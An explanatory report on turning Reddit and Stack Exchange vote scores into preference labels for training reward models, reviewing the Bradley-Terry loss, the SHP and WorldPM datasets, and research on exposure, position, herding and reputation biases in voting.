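# Community vote scores as preference labels, and when the order of scores reflects quality

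## What vote scores are and how they become preference labels

Reddit is a discussion site made up of topic forums called subreddits. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. On both, readers can vote an answer up or down, and the site shows the running total, called the vote score, beside the answer. Millions of answers now have vote scores.

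To train chatbots to give answers that people like, developers of language models need many preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. They use these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that predicts which answers people would prefer. Hiring people to compare answers is slow and expensive. A forum thread with two scored answers looks like a comparison already made, so developers label the higher-scored answer as the better one. But a score also depends on how many people saw the answer, when they saw it and how earlier voters had voted, so the higher-scored answer is not always better.

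### The score on each site

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford compiled the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from Reddit comments. According to their documentation, a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus 1, so a comment without votes has a score of 1. The extra point doesn't affect the difference between two scores, but it does affect their ratio. For example, a comment with one net upvote has a score of 2, twice the score of a comment with none.

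On Stack Exchange, the score is upvotes minus downvotes. The person who asked the question can also accept one answer by marking it with a checkmark. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the mark means only that the answer worked for the asker. Some askers never return to accept an answer, and some don't move the mark when a better answer arrives. According to Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for questions about itself, most of the sites, though not Stack Overflow, pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, so the asker's choice can determine which answer later voters read first.

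A net score does not show how many upvotes and downvotes an answer received. On Stack Exchange, a score of 14 may come from 14 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 114 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Scores also depend on traffic, since busy subreddits and busy posts produce higher numbers. Scores of 40 under one post and 12 under another are therefore very weak evidence of which answer is better, so developers compare answers only within a single thread.

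### From two scores to one label

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, takes a post as the prompt and draws two of its responses at random, requiring only that their net votes differ. The response with more net votes is labeled as preferred. Stanford also requires that the higher-scored comment was posted later, so that a head start cannot explain its lead.

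Training then needs a link between the reward model's numbers and the labels. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the number that the reward model gives to answer A. The probability that A wins against B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 in A's favour gives about 0.88. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only when compared with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

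The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner:

loss = −log P(better beats worse) = log(1 + exp(r(worse) − r(better))).

The loss is about 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, about 0.13 when the labelled winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, and about 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs, which raises the rewards of labelled winners relative to those of labelled losers. This effect is strongest when the model ranks a pair contrary to its label. The model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

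Developers use the trained reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty if the chatbot drifts too far from its starting point. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot is left unchanged, but it writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Both methods favor answers that the reward model scores highly, so if forum voters like jokes and the reward model has learned this preference, the chatbot's users will get more jokes.

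### Four comments about sugar

*VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) reproduces a thread from SHP that shows what information is kept and lost when vote scores become preference labels. The poster had baked a cheesecake with 190 grams of sugar instead of the 347 in the recipe, and found it delicious but very rich. In the title, they asked whether anybody else almost always cuts the sugar. In the text, they asked why recipes call for so much and whether some bakes really need it.

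The top comment, with a score of 101, explained that sugar balances the richness of the cream cheese, sour cream, eggs and butter. A comment with a score of 15 came from someone who always halves the sugar so they can taste more than sweetness. Another, at 14, came from someone who cuts it by a quarter to a half for much the same reason. The last, at 9, was from a pastry chef in Brazil who finds the traditional recipes there too sweet and reduces the sugar at home. The top comment addresses why recipes contain so much sugar, while the other three mostly answer the question in the title.

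Four comments make six pairs:

| Higher score | Lower score | Difference | Ratio | Plain label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 15 | 86 | 6.7 | higher-scored comment is better |
| 101 | 14 | 87 | 7.2 | higher-scored comment is better |
| 101 | 9 | 92 | 11.2 | higher-scored comment is better |
| 15 | 14 | 1 | 1.1 | higher-scored comment is better |
| 15 | 9 | 6 | 1.7 | higher-scored comment is better |
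| 14 | 9 | 5 | 1.6 | higher-scored comment is better |

Cho and colleagues object that the last column never changes, because the loss has no term for the scores. If the reward model currently gives both comments in each pair the same reward, the loss pushes the rewards apart just as strongly for scores of 15 and 14 as for 101 and 9. Worse, a yes-or-no label implies that the winner wins every time, so the loss on that pair keeps shrinking however large the reward gap becomes. Nothing in the thread supports that implication for two people who both like less sugar.

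If one reader who upvoted the 15-point comment had upvoted the 14-point one instead, the label for that pair would have flipped. For the pair scored 101 and 9, 47 readers would have had to switch. To reflect such differences, Cho and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with a soft label, which is a probability computed from the two scores. They give no posting times for the four comments, so it is unclear which of the six pairs would pass Stanford's timing rule.

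### A score is not a contest between two answers

Readers voted on each comment separately, or not at all. Some upvoted both, and others may have left the page after reading only one. The scores of 15 and 14 therefore come from overlapping groups of unknown size, not from 29 people choosing between the two comments.

In a head-to-head vote, one person sees both answers and picks one, which is the kind of event the Bradley-Terry formula describes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) collected this kind of feedback at Anthropic. They showed users two responses from a language model and typically asked for the more helpful and honest one.

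Suppose 100 readers see two answers, find both useful, and all think the first is slightly better. If they upvote every answer they find useful, the scores tie and the thread yields no preference pair. In a head-to-head vote, the same readers would choose the first answer 100 to 0. Two answers that would split readers evenly in a head-to-head vote can also end up with very different scores because one had more readers. Turning scores into pairs, unlike holding a head-to-head vote, therefore requires assuming that people who saw both answers would pick the one with more net approval. This is often true, but the formula does not detect or correct cases where it is false.

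One advantage of a forum score is that it combines many people's votes, whereas a head-to-head label usually records one person's preference on one occasion. Stanford describes the labels in its SHP dataset as collective preferences and those in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset as individual ones.

### Why developers turned to forums

Researchers use vote scores as preference labels mainly because there are so many of them. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), annotators comparing paragraph-length answers reported spending an average of 2 minutes per pair, and many pairs took careful thought. Wang and colleagues drew about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. At 2 minutes each, judging every pair once would take 500,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 250 people, with no time for checking each other's work. HH-RLHF, by comparison, has 91,000 examples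 by Stanford's count. Forum labels cost almost nothing because voters have already read the answers, unpaid and for their own reasons.

Voters may also know more about the subject than annotators do. Most of the annotators in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* were computer science graduate students, and they had to judge answers on history, politics and biology. They often did not know the topic, and said that experts would be better judges of factual correctness. People who vote in a forum for engineers or historians at least chose the subject, though nobody tests their knowledge of it.

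The first large datasets of this type contained no preferences. For *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) gathered 272,000 questions from the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. They kept a question only if it and at least one of its answers had a score of 2 or more. They used the highest-scored answer as the reference, the text for a model to imitate and for evaluators to compare the model's output with. In 63% of the threads, at least one other answer also scored 2 or more, but they did not pair the answers to make preference labels.

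Askell and colleagues did so two years later. They added a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary language-model training and the final training on a small set of human comparisons. They wrote that high-quality human data "may be expensive" and hoped that a model trained first on millions of rough public preferences would need fewer careful ones. Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million training pairs, about 70% of the total, ranked by a logarithm of upvotes with a bonus point for the accepted answer. Another 1.1 million came from a list of subreddits they trusted, and each pair consisted of two comment chains that differed only in the last comment. The remaining 1.4 million came from Wikipedia and did not use votes. Editors there revert suspected vandalism, and Askell and colleagues labelled the restored text as better than the vandalised text.

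According to Stanford, Anthropic did not release its Reddit data. SHP provided a public alternative with 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, including forums on cooking, law, physics and philosophy. Its successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023), has between 1 and 10 million examples and adds data from Stack Exchange. *WorldPM* followed in 2025 with 15 million pairs.

### What the label should track

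A label of "better" is incomplete until someone specifies its target quality, which is the property the label should track. For forum votes, there are three candidates.

One of the three is community approval, meaning what the forum's members would favour if each voted independently. Scores come closer to measuring this than the other two, but they don't match it exactly because they are public during voting and a high score attracts more upvotes. Stanford therefore warns that SHP's labels may differ from the result of a vote in which nobody could see the count.

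Another kind of quality is helpfulness, as judged by raters from outside the forum who read both answers and say which serves the asker better. Stanford wants its labels to reflect helpfulness. But Cho and colleagues found a thread in SHP about why the same shower water feels different on the head and on the body. A comment with 21 points mentioned the uneven spread of nerves and suggested searching for the rest, while a comment with 9 points explained how hair absorbs heat and holds cooler water against the scalp. Cho and colleagues regard the 21-point comment as engaging but not a clear answer, and plain labelling can still make it the preferred answer.

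The last is correctness. The graduate students' difficulties suggest that outside raters cannot reliably judge it. When Fan and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether an answer was correct and gave them an "I don't know" option, the workers chose it only about 8% of the time. Fan and colleagues also examined 500 of their top-scored answers and judged that 94.5% fully addressed the question. That is reassuring about top answers as a group, but it doesn't show whether the top answer was more correct than the runner-up, which is what a preference label implies.

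In computer security, the answers a community rates highest are not always correct. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) compared 785 Stack Overflow answers containing secure code with 644 containing insecure code and found that the insecure answers had higher scores. The researchers concluded that readers cannot use community feedback to tell secure suggestions from insecure ones. A reward model trained on the same feedback would be no better able to do so. The study compared the two groups as a whole, not answers to the same question, so it does not show what share of preference pairs would be mislabeled. The insecure answers also had nearly twice as many views (36,508 versus 18,713), so some of their lead in score may reflect the size of the audience more than its opinion.

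## Why a better comment can get a lower score

A comment's vote score is roughly its exposure (the number of potential voters who saw it) times its approval rate (the net votes it earns per viewer). If 1,000 people see a comment that earns 5 net votes per 100 viewers, it gains 50 votes. If another comment in the same thread earns 15 per 100 but reaches only 200 people, it gains 30. In a preference pair made from these scores, the second comment would be labeled the worse answer even though its approval rate is three times as high.

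Comparing answers only within a thread removes differences in traffic between threads, but one answer can still get more exposure than another because it came earlier or sat higher on the page. Approval rates can also differ for reasons unrelated to the text, because voters see the running score and the author's name, and because only some readers vote.

### A head start

An early answer collects votes before later ones exist. If most of a thread's audience arrives in the first few hours, most voters never see an answer written the next day, however good it is. Reddit also displays only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, and Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that popular posts often draw thousands, which leaves many comments unseen.

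Repeat submissions of the same link to Reddit suggest how much the timing of a post matters. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) reports Eric Gilbert's finding that users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The link was the same each time, so its content cannot explain the difference, though the title or subreddit may have changed.

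The head start from posting early is harder to measure than the effect of an extra vote, because researchers can't easily assign posting times at random. Stanford's timing rule is a response to this head start. An early answer has more time to collect votes, and its first votes can also move it up the page.

### Position on the page

People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so items near the top get more votes, an effect called position bias. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, measured it on Reddit with a browser extension that logged the clicks, page loads and votes of 309 volunteers for a year, about 1.8 million interactions. A user was about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Users re-sorted the list in only 3% of page loads.

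Position explains only part of the factor of four. Reddit ranks posts partly by votes, so the top post may also be more interesting than the tenth. The page break is better evidence of position's effect. Reddit put 25 posts on a page, and browsing fell sharply between the 25th and the 26th. Posts at those two ranks should be nearly equal in quality, so most of that drop must come from the layout. These figures are for posts, which appear as a list of headlines. Comment readers scroll through full text, so the top comment's advantage could be larger or smaller.

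Experiments that change the order of posts give more direct evidence. Lerman and Hogg, whose work Glenski and Weninger summarise, had people read and rate posts under several ordering rules. Random order gave the least biased ratings, but it also showed people a lot of dull material. When Lerman and Hogg ordered posts by votes already received, small early differences led to highly inconsistent final ratings.

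### Votes set position, and position brings votes

By default, Stack Exchange sorts answers by score, so an answer with more votes appears higher on the page, more people read it, and it gets even more votes.

This loop can keep a better answer below a worse one. Suppose the top slot in a thread gets 200 readers an hour and the second slot gets 100. Answer A earns 6 net votes per 100 readers, and answer B, which is better, earns 9. A is posted an hour before B and has 12 votes when B arrives. A stays in the top slot, so it gains 12 votes an hour while B gains 9. Ten hours later the scores are 132 and 90. If the site had split the same 300 hourly readers evenly once B arrived, B would have gained 4.5 votes an hour on A and taken the lead in under three hours.

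B can overtake A from the second slot only if the ratio of B's approval rate to A's is greater than the ratio of A's exposure to B's. A has twice B's exposure, but B's approval rate is only 1.5 times A's, so B stays behind. If B earned 15 votes per 100 readers, it would gain 15 votes an hour, catch A after four hours and then take the top slot. The loop therefore keeps a weak comment on top unless a rival is much better.

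Reddit's default order for comments weakens the loop. Glenski and Weninger say the site ranks comments by the ratio of upvotes to downvotes, so extra readers who vote in the same proportions don't move a comment up. Reddit's posts are closer to the example, because their default ranking favours posts that gather many votes quickly.

### One random vote on a news site

Voters see a comment's current score before they vote, and it may influence their choice. This effect is called herding. Ordinary vote records can't establish it, because comments with many early upvotes may receive many later ones just because they are good. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to assign early votes without regard to quality.

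In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) describe an experiment on a Reddit-like news site that they agreed not to name. Between December 2010 and May 2011, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to start with an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or no artificial vote. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received an upvote, 1,942 received a downvote and 95,290 received neither.

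The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. It also raised the final score by 25% on average and, according to MIT News, made a very high score 30% more likely. The comments received 308,515 later ratings, about three each, so the average effect was small in absolute terms, at most about one point for a typical comment.

Artificial downvotes worked differently because some readers followed them while others upvoted the comment to compensate. Taylor's own summary of the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), says that these two reactions cancelled out in the long-run scores. Readers did not correct for artificial upvotes in this way. According to a passage from the paper on the experiment, quoted in the forum post *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*, comments with an artificial upvote drew downvotes about as often as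 comments in the control group.

Position can't explain the 25% effect, because this site ordered comments by time and an extra vote did not move them. A friendlier crowd doesn't seem to explain it either. The artificial votes attracted more voters, but Taylor and his co-authors found little evidence that these were a different kind of people. The share of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

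Herding also varied by topic, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Preference pairs from programming forums may contain less of it than pairs from political ones, although the experiment covered only one site and nobody has shown why the topics differ. Asking voters would not settle the matter. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

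### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do affect position. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and, with equal odds, gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. The vote came after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups. They collected 93,019 posts.

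One upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5.15%. These averages can mislead because a few posts receive enormous scores while most receive almost none. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the same data, also gives medians. The median post scored 2 with or without the extra upvote, and 1 with a downvote. Most of the upvote's effect was on posts that did well. A post with the artificial upvote was 7.9% more likely than a control post to reach a score of 1,000, and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Few posts score that high, and the paper gives no margin of error for these two figures.

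A second program did the same with the newest comment on the post at the top of Reddit's "rising" list. The pattern reversed for comments. An upvote did not significantly raise the average final score, while a downvote cut it by 37.4%.

| Site and items | Default order | Effect of one upvote on average score | Effect of one downvote on average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed news site, comments | by time | +25% | no significant change |
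| Reddit, posts | by votes and age | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit, comments | by ratio of upvotes to downvotes | no significant change | −37% |

Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for posts to visibility, because the extra vote lifts the post, more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. Visibility may also explain the heavy penalty on comments. In a large thread, a single downvote can push a new comment out of the 200 that Reddit displays, and readers don't correct the score of a comment they no longer see. On the unnamed site, readers who thought a downvote unfair still saw the comment and could upvote it to compensate. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the program did not record where in the thread each comment stood.

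The comment figures deserve less trust than those for posts. The paper's introduction gives a total of 128,316 comments, but the three groups (35,704 upvoted, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 untouched) add up to 96,486. Counting the downvoted group twice gives the larger number. The unequal group sizes are a more serious problem. If each comment had the same chance of joining each group, the sizes should differ by a few hundred at most, as they do for posts, but they differ by as much as 6,752. Either the chances were not equal or comments dropped out of the groups at different rates, and if the missing comments were unusual, the comparison is biased.

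Neither team reported how often a random vote reversed the order of two answers in a thread, which is the figure developers of reward models would find most useful. An average shift of 11% or 25% could reverse many close pairs but would rarely reverse a pair with scores as far apart as 101 and 9.

### Estimating reputation bias from vote records

Dev and colleagues could not run experiments on Stack Exchange, so they used a public copy of its records from September 2017. They studied 1.9 million answers from three sites, on the English language, mathematics and general computing. Among other biases, they looked for reputation bias, the extra votes an answer gets because of who wrote it. Stack Exchange shows each author's reputation score beside the answer, along with gold, silver and bronze badges for past achievements.

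An ordinary regression of scores on author reputation can't separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of skill, because skilled authors write better answers, which earn them both reputation and votes. Dev and colleagues tried to separate the two with an instrument, a variable that changes an author's reputation and has no other link to the score.

The explanation uses an example from economics. People with more ability may both stay in education longer and earn more, so comparing the wages of graduates and non-graduates misstates the effect of college on wages. Growing up near a college makes people more likely to attend one. If living nearby affects wages in no other way, researchers can estimate the effect of college by taking the difference in average wages between people who grew up near a college and people who grew up far from one, and dividing it by the difference in their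 college attendance rates.

An instrument must be correlated with the suspected cause, affect the outcome only through that cause, and share no causes with the outcome. Data can confirm only the correlation, so the other two conditions must be justified by argument.

Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered, including their numbers of views and favourites, as an instrument for reputation. An answer to a popular question collects more votes, and so builds more reputation, than an equally good answer to a less popular one. The researchers rejected the number of past answers as an instrument because practice may make people better at answering. They also adjusted for the popularity of the current question.

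With this method, the estimated effect of gold badges was 1.6 to 2.2 times the ordinary regression estimate. On the English site, the ordinary coefficient was 0.18, with badges and votes both on a logarithmic scale. A coefficient twice as large would mean that an author's first gold badge raises an answer's score from 9 to about 12. Dev and colleagues found moderate effects for silver badges and small ones for bronze badges and the reputation score.

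There is good reason to doubt these numbers, because past popularity raises an author's reputation score and all three badge counts together, but each model includes only one of these signals and attributes the whole effect to it. With a single instrument, the estimate is the instrument's effect on votes divided by its effect on the signal. The effect on votes is the same in every model, but the effect on a rare badge's count is small, so that badge gets a large coefficient. That alone could give gold a larger coefficient than silver, and silver a larger one than bronze, even if voters ignored badge colour.

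The instruments are also totals over all of an author's past answers, so they grow with the number of answers, the quantity Dev and colleagues rejected. Different instruments also give different results. For gold badges on the English site, views of past questions give a coefficient of 0.71 and favourites give 0.54, each with a margin of about 0.01. If both instruments met the conditions and the effect were the same for all authors, the two coefficients would roughly agree. The study makes it likely that a well-known author gets some extra votes, but how many is uncertain.

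### Herding and position on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange sorts answers by score, so an answer with more early votes usually has a better position too, and it is hard to tell whether its score or its position brings the later votes. For each question, Dev and colleagues found the moment when a set share of all votes on its answers had come in, trying shares from 5% to 30%. They then estimated together how an answer's score and position at that moment affected the votes it received afterwards.

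Quality is again the hidden factor, since a good answer attracts votes both early and late. The study used the time between question and answer, and the answer's place in the order of arrival, as instruments for early votes and position. Its argument is that being second to answer affects both of these, and affects later votes only through them.

The ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. If these corrections are right, about half of the apparent herding in ordinary vote records has another cause, most likely that good answers attract votes both early and late. Position on the page would also matter more than those records suggest. An experiment by Hogg and colleagues, which Dev and colleagues cite, supports this. It found that displayed votes affected an item's popularity about half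 as much as its position did.

The argument for these instruments also has gaps. Late answerers can read earlier answers and improve on them, so arrival order may be linked to quality. Experts may also answer faster. Dev and colleagues adjust for this using the author's reputation, but concede that reputation is a poor measure of expertise. They also measure position from votes alone, which ignores the pinning of accepted answers. An early answer has more time to win the asker's checkmark, and the checkmark can bring votes unrelated to the early score.

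### Who votes

The approval rate in a score covers only the people who voted, who are a small and unrepresentative part of the audience. In the browsing study by Glenski and colleagues, about half of the 309 users voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. Frequent voters therefore influence scores far more than people who only read. If frequent voters prefer jokes or short answers, those comments will score higher.

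Many voters also vote on very little information. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the content or the comments. The problem should be smaller for the comments that developers turn into preference pairs, because a comment's text is normally on the screen when someone votes on it, while a post may show only a headline until the reader clicks through to the article. The participants were also volunteers recruited through posts on Reddit, so they may not be typical.

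Some voters act together. Glenski and Weninger distinguish vote brigading, in which a large group agrees to vote a post up or down, from vote nudging, in which an author asks a few friends for upvotes while the post is new. In the reverse of nudging, an author downvotes competing posts. Sites can detect most brigades, and Reddit encouraged links between rival communities that let visitors read but not vote. Nudging is much harder to detect, and Glenski and Weninger say it is difficult to know how common it is.

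The experiment shows what a single vote can achieve, whether it is an upvote on a new post or a downvote on someone else's comment. The downvote is especially damaging to preference labels, because an author who downvotes a rival answer lowers the score of only one answer in a future pair.

Defences against vote manipulation can add errors to scores. In 2014 Reddit replaced its public vote totals with a points system. Its administrators said the rankings were accurate even where the displayed scores might not be. A gap of one or two points between comments may therefore come partly from how the scores are displayed.

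### What more votes can and cannot fix

Some of these errors, though not all, become small once a thread has a few hundred votes. Chance error from who happened to vote averages out as votes accumulate. A fixed number of extra votes, from a head start or a few friends, also shrinks relative to the total, provided that later readers see both answers equally often.

When votes determine the order in which answers appear, later votes can widen an early lead instead of correcting it. In the example of answers A and B, the worse answer began with a lead of 12 votes and was 42 ahead ten hours later. The additional votes made the wrong order look more certain. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt, considers the general question of whether an early lead becomes permanent or corrects itself. The outcome depends on whether the feedback from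 earlier votes is strong enough to outweigh the difference in quality.

On the unnamed news site, readers corrected the downvotes, but upvoted comments still had higher final scores. On Reddit, an upvote added an hour after a comment appeared had no significant effect, so a stray vote matters less once a comment is no longer new. For posts, delaying the upvote by an hour made little difference to its effect. An early upvote also gave no advantage at the median, and its advantage was greatest among posts with very high scores. This is the opposite of what one would expect if large numbers of votes cancelled out its effect.

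Reputation bias should not fade as votes accumulate either. Each new voter sees the author's badges, and later voters usually see more of them because authors keep collecting them. More votes also don't correct for the voters' particular tastes. A thousand votes from people who like jokes measure their liking for jokes more precisely than ten votes do, but they don't bring the score closer to what other readers would find helpful.

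A high vote count therefore makes it less likely that the order of scores is due to chance, but it does little to correct for unequal exposure, a famous author or unrepresentative voters. The size of the quality difference also matters. An answer that readers like far more than its rival can overcome a poor position, as B did at 15 votes per 100 readers, but one they like only slightly more may stay behind for as long as the thread is open.

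## When the order of scores matches the order of quality

Two distorted scores can still be in the right order. A score is roughly exposure times approval rate, so unequal exposure reverses the order only when the worse answer's lead in exposure is proportionally larger than the better answer's lead in approval rate.

Suppose answer A earns 6 net votes per 100 viewers and answer B earns 12, but 1,000 people see A and only 200 see B. The expected scores are 60 for A and 24 for B, so the better answer ranks lower. B would need more than 500 viewers to outscore A. If the view counts were swapped, the expected scores would be 12 for A and 120 for B. The order would then be right, but B's score would be ten times A's even though B earns votes at only twice the rate.

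The order of scores matches the order of approval rates if both answers get similar exposure, enough people vote that chance rarely decides the order, earlier votes have little influence on later ones, and the same kinds of people vote on both answers. For the scores to work as preference labels, approval must also track the quality the labels are meant to measure. This is true almost by definition for community approval, but needs separate evidence for helpfulness or correctness.

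The kinds of people who vote can change while voting is open. A link that reaches the top of a subreddit may appear on Reddit's front page. Stoddard (2015) points out in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* that a different population votes on it there. If a subreddit's regulars prefer a technical answer and front-page visitors prefer an anecdote, the order of the scores depends on how many of each group vote.

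### How many votes are enough

Even with equal exposure, the better answer can fall behind by chance. The simplest model of this variation is the Poisson distribution, which applies to counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. If two answers have expected scores of 12 and 10, the difference between their scores averages 2, with a standard deviation of √(12 + 10), or about 4.7. Under a normal approximation, the better answer scores higher in about 68% of pairs that don't tie.

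With expected scores of 120 and 100, the better answer leads in about 92% of untied pairs. Ten times as many votes make the average gap ten times as large, but the standard deviation only about three times as large. The ratio between the scores matters too:

| Expected scores | Share of untied pairs in which the better answer leads |
|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 68% |
| 20 and 10 | 97% |
| 120 and 100 | 92% |
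| 1,200 and 1,000 | over 99.9% |

These figures are optimistic, partly because they assume equal exposure. In the example of A and B, with expected scores of 60 and 24, B would score higher in fewer than one pair in 10,000, so the votes would almost always produce the wrong label.

The figures also apply only if nobody downvotes. If the expected score of 12 comes from 62 upvotes and 50 downvotes, and the expected score of 10 from 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes, the better answer has the higher score in only about 55% of untied pairs.

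Stoddard also found that vote counts on Reddit vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. If the variance were twice the Poisson variance, the 92% in the table would fall to about 83%.

### Eight runs of the same music market

A forum thread happens only once, so nobody can check whether the same answers would finish in the same order again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Across two experiments, 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs.

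Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the participants who saw no counts, which in this report's terms is approval without herding.

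In the first experiment, the site arranged the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much as Stack Exchange orders answers. The worlds differed more from one another in the second experiment. Both the layout and the order had changed, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

Better songs were more successful on average. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied the most in rank. The best songs varied the most in their share of downloads, because a few hits got a large part of all downloads. A preference label uses only the order of two scores, so the result for ranks matters more here. It suggests that a pair with one of the best and one of the worst songs would usually get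 the right label, while in a pair from the middle, either song could easily be labeled as better.

In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008) inverted the popularity figures people saw, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### How much better an answer has to be

Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation of why the middle is less stable in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*. They hired about 1,800 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to answer questions such as how many dots were in a picture. One group typed their own guesses. The other two groups chose the better of two randomly generated answers, and one of them was told that the first answer was more popular.

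Their model has three kinds of choice. A fraction r of choices are random. Of the remaining choices, a fraction p go to whichever answer is listed first. All other choices go to the answer closer to the person's own guess, and s is the share of these that favour the better answer. If the better answer is listed second, the probability that the next person chooses it is

r/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)s.

To be sure of reaching the top eventually, the better answer must win more than half of the choices even from second place. Setting the expression above 1/2 and rearranging gives

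s > 1 / (2(1 − p)).

The random choices cancel out because they split evenly between the two answers. In the experiment, p was 0.05 without the popularity label and 0.21 with it, which gives thresholds of about 53% and 63%. So a better answer that 60% of people would choose on its merits can stay in second place once the other answer carries the label. In simulations with p at 0.2, a worse answer of similar quality often ranked first even after 20,000 votes. If p is 0.5 or more, no difference in quality guarantees the right order.

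The threshold also depends on the task. With the popularity label, p was about 0.15 on questions about the ratio of two lengths or areas and 0.36 on the dot-counting questions, where the typical guess was further from the truth. These values give thresholds of about 59% and 78%. People seem to rely more on the order of the list when they find an answer hard to judge, and voters in a difficult technical thread may do the same.

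The model implies that the best and worst songs in Music Lab differ enough from most other songs to clear the threshold, while two middling songs often don't. The percentages themselves don't apply to forums, because participants had to choose exactly one of two answers, while a forum reader can upvote both or neither, and a thread often has more than two answers.

### Links on Reddit and Hacker News

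Stoddard estimated the score that each link would get if equal numbers of people saw it and nobody saw its current score. He estimated these scores because Reddit has no group of voters who see every post in random order without scores. He did this for links on several subreddits and on Hacker News, a programming and technology site where readers can upvote links but not downvote them.

In late May and early June 2014, he recorded each link's votes and position every ten minutes. The same link appeared in several positions, and each position held many links, so a regression could separate the effect of the link from the effect of the position:

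expected votes in ten minutes = exp(link effect + position effect + b × age + c × log(current score)).

The link effect is the estimate of quality. For Reddit, Stoddard also adjusted for the share of votes that were upvotes. He tested the method on the Music Lab data by fitting it to the eight worlds, then predicting downloads among participants who saw the songs in random order without download counts. The predictions were too low by a roughly constant factor but otherwise closely matched the real downloads.

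He then measured the rank correlation between estimated quality and score, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column of the table shows this correlation as the share of randomly drawn pairs in which the better link has the higher score. The conversion is approximate and assumes that quality and score, suitably rescaled, follow a joint normal distribution.

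| Community | Rank correlation | Approximate share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 80% |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 78% |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 72% |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 72% |
| r/news | 0.59 | 71% |
| Music Lab | 0.57 | 70% |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 69% |

Stoddard found the relationship surprisingly strong. Few mediocre links became very popular, and few excellent ones got low scores. But by the same numbers, preference pairs made from these links would have label noise of about 20% to 31%, even if the target were community approval.

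The true noise is probably higher, because the quality estimates and the scores come partly from the same votes. A lucky run of votes raises both and makes them agree more than they should. For r/news and r/pics, Stoddard also dropped the term for the current score because it produced implausible position effects, so the quality estimates for those two subreddits may include some herding.

The sample also leaves out most of the links that readers ignored. Of about 5,000 links submitted to Hacker News during the study, only about 1,500 reached the main ranking, and some of those benefited from luck. Stoddard compared links that entered the ranking with exactly 3 upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission, so their starting page depended mainly on which other links were there at the time. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those that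 started on the second.

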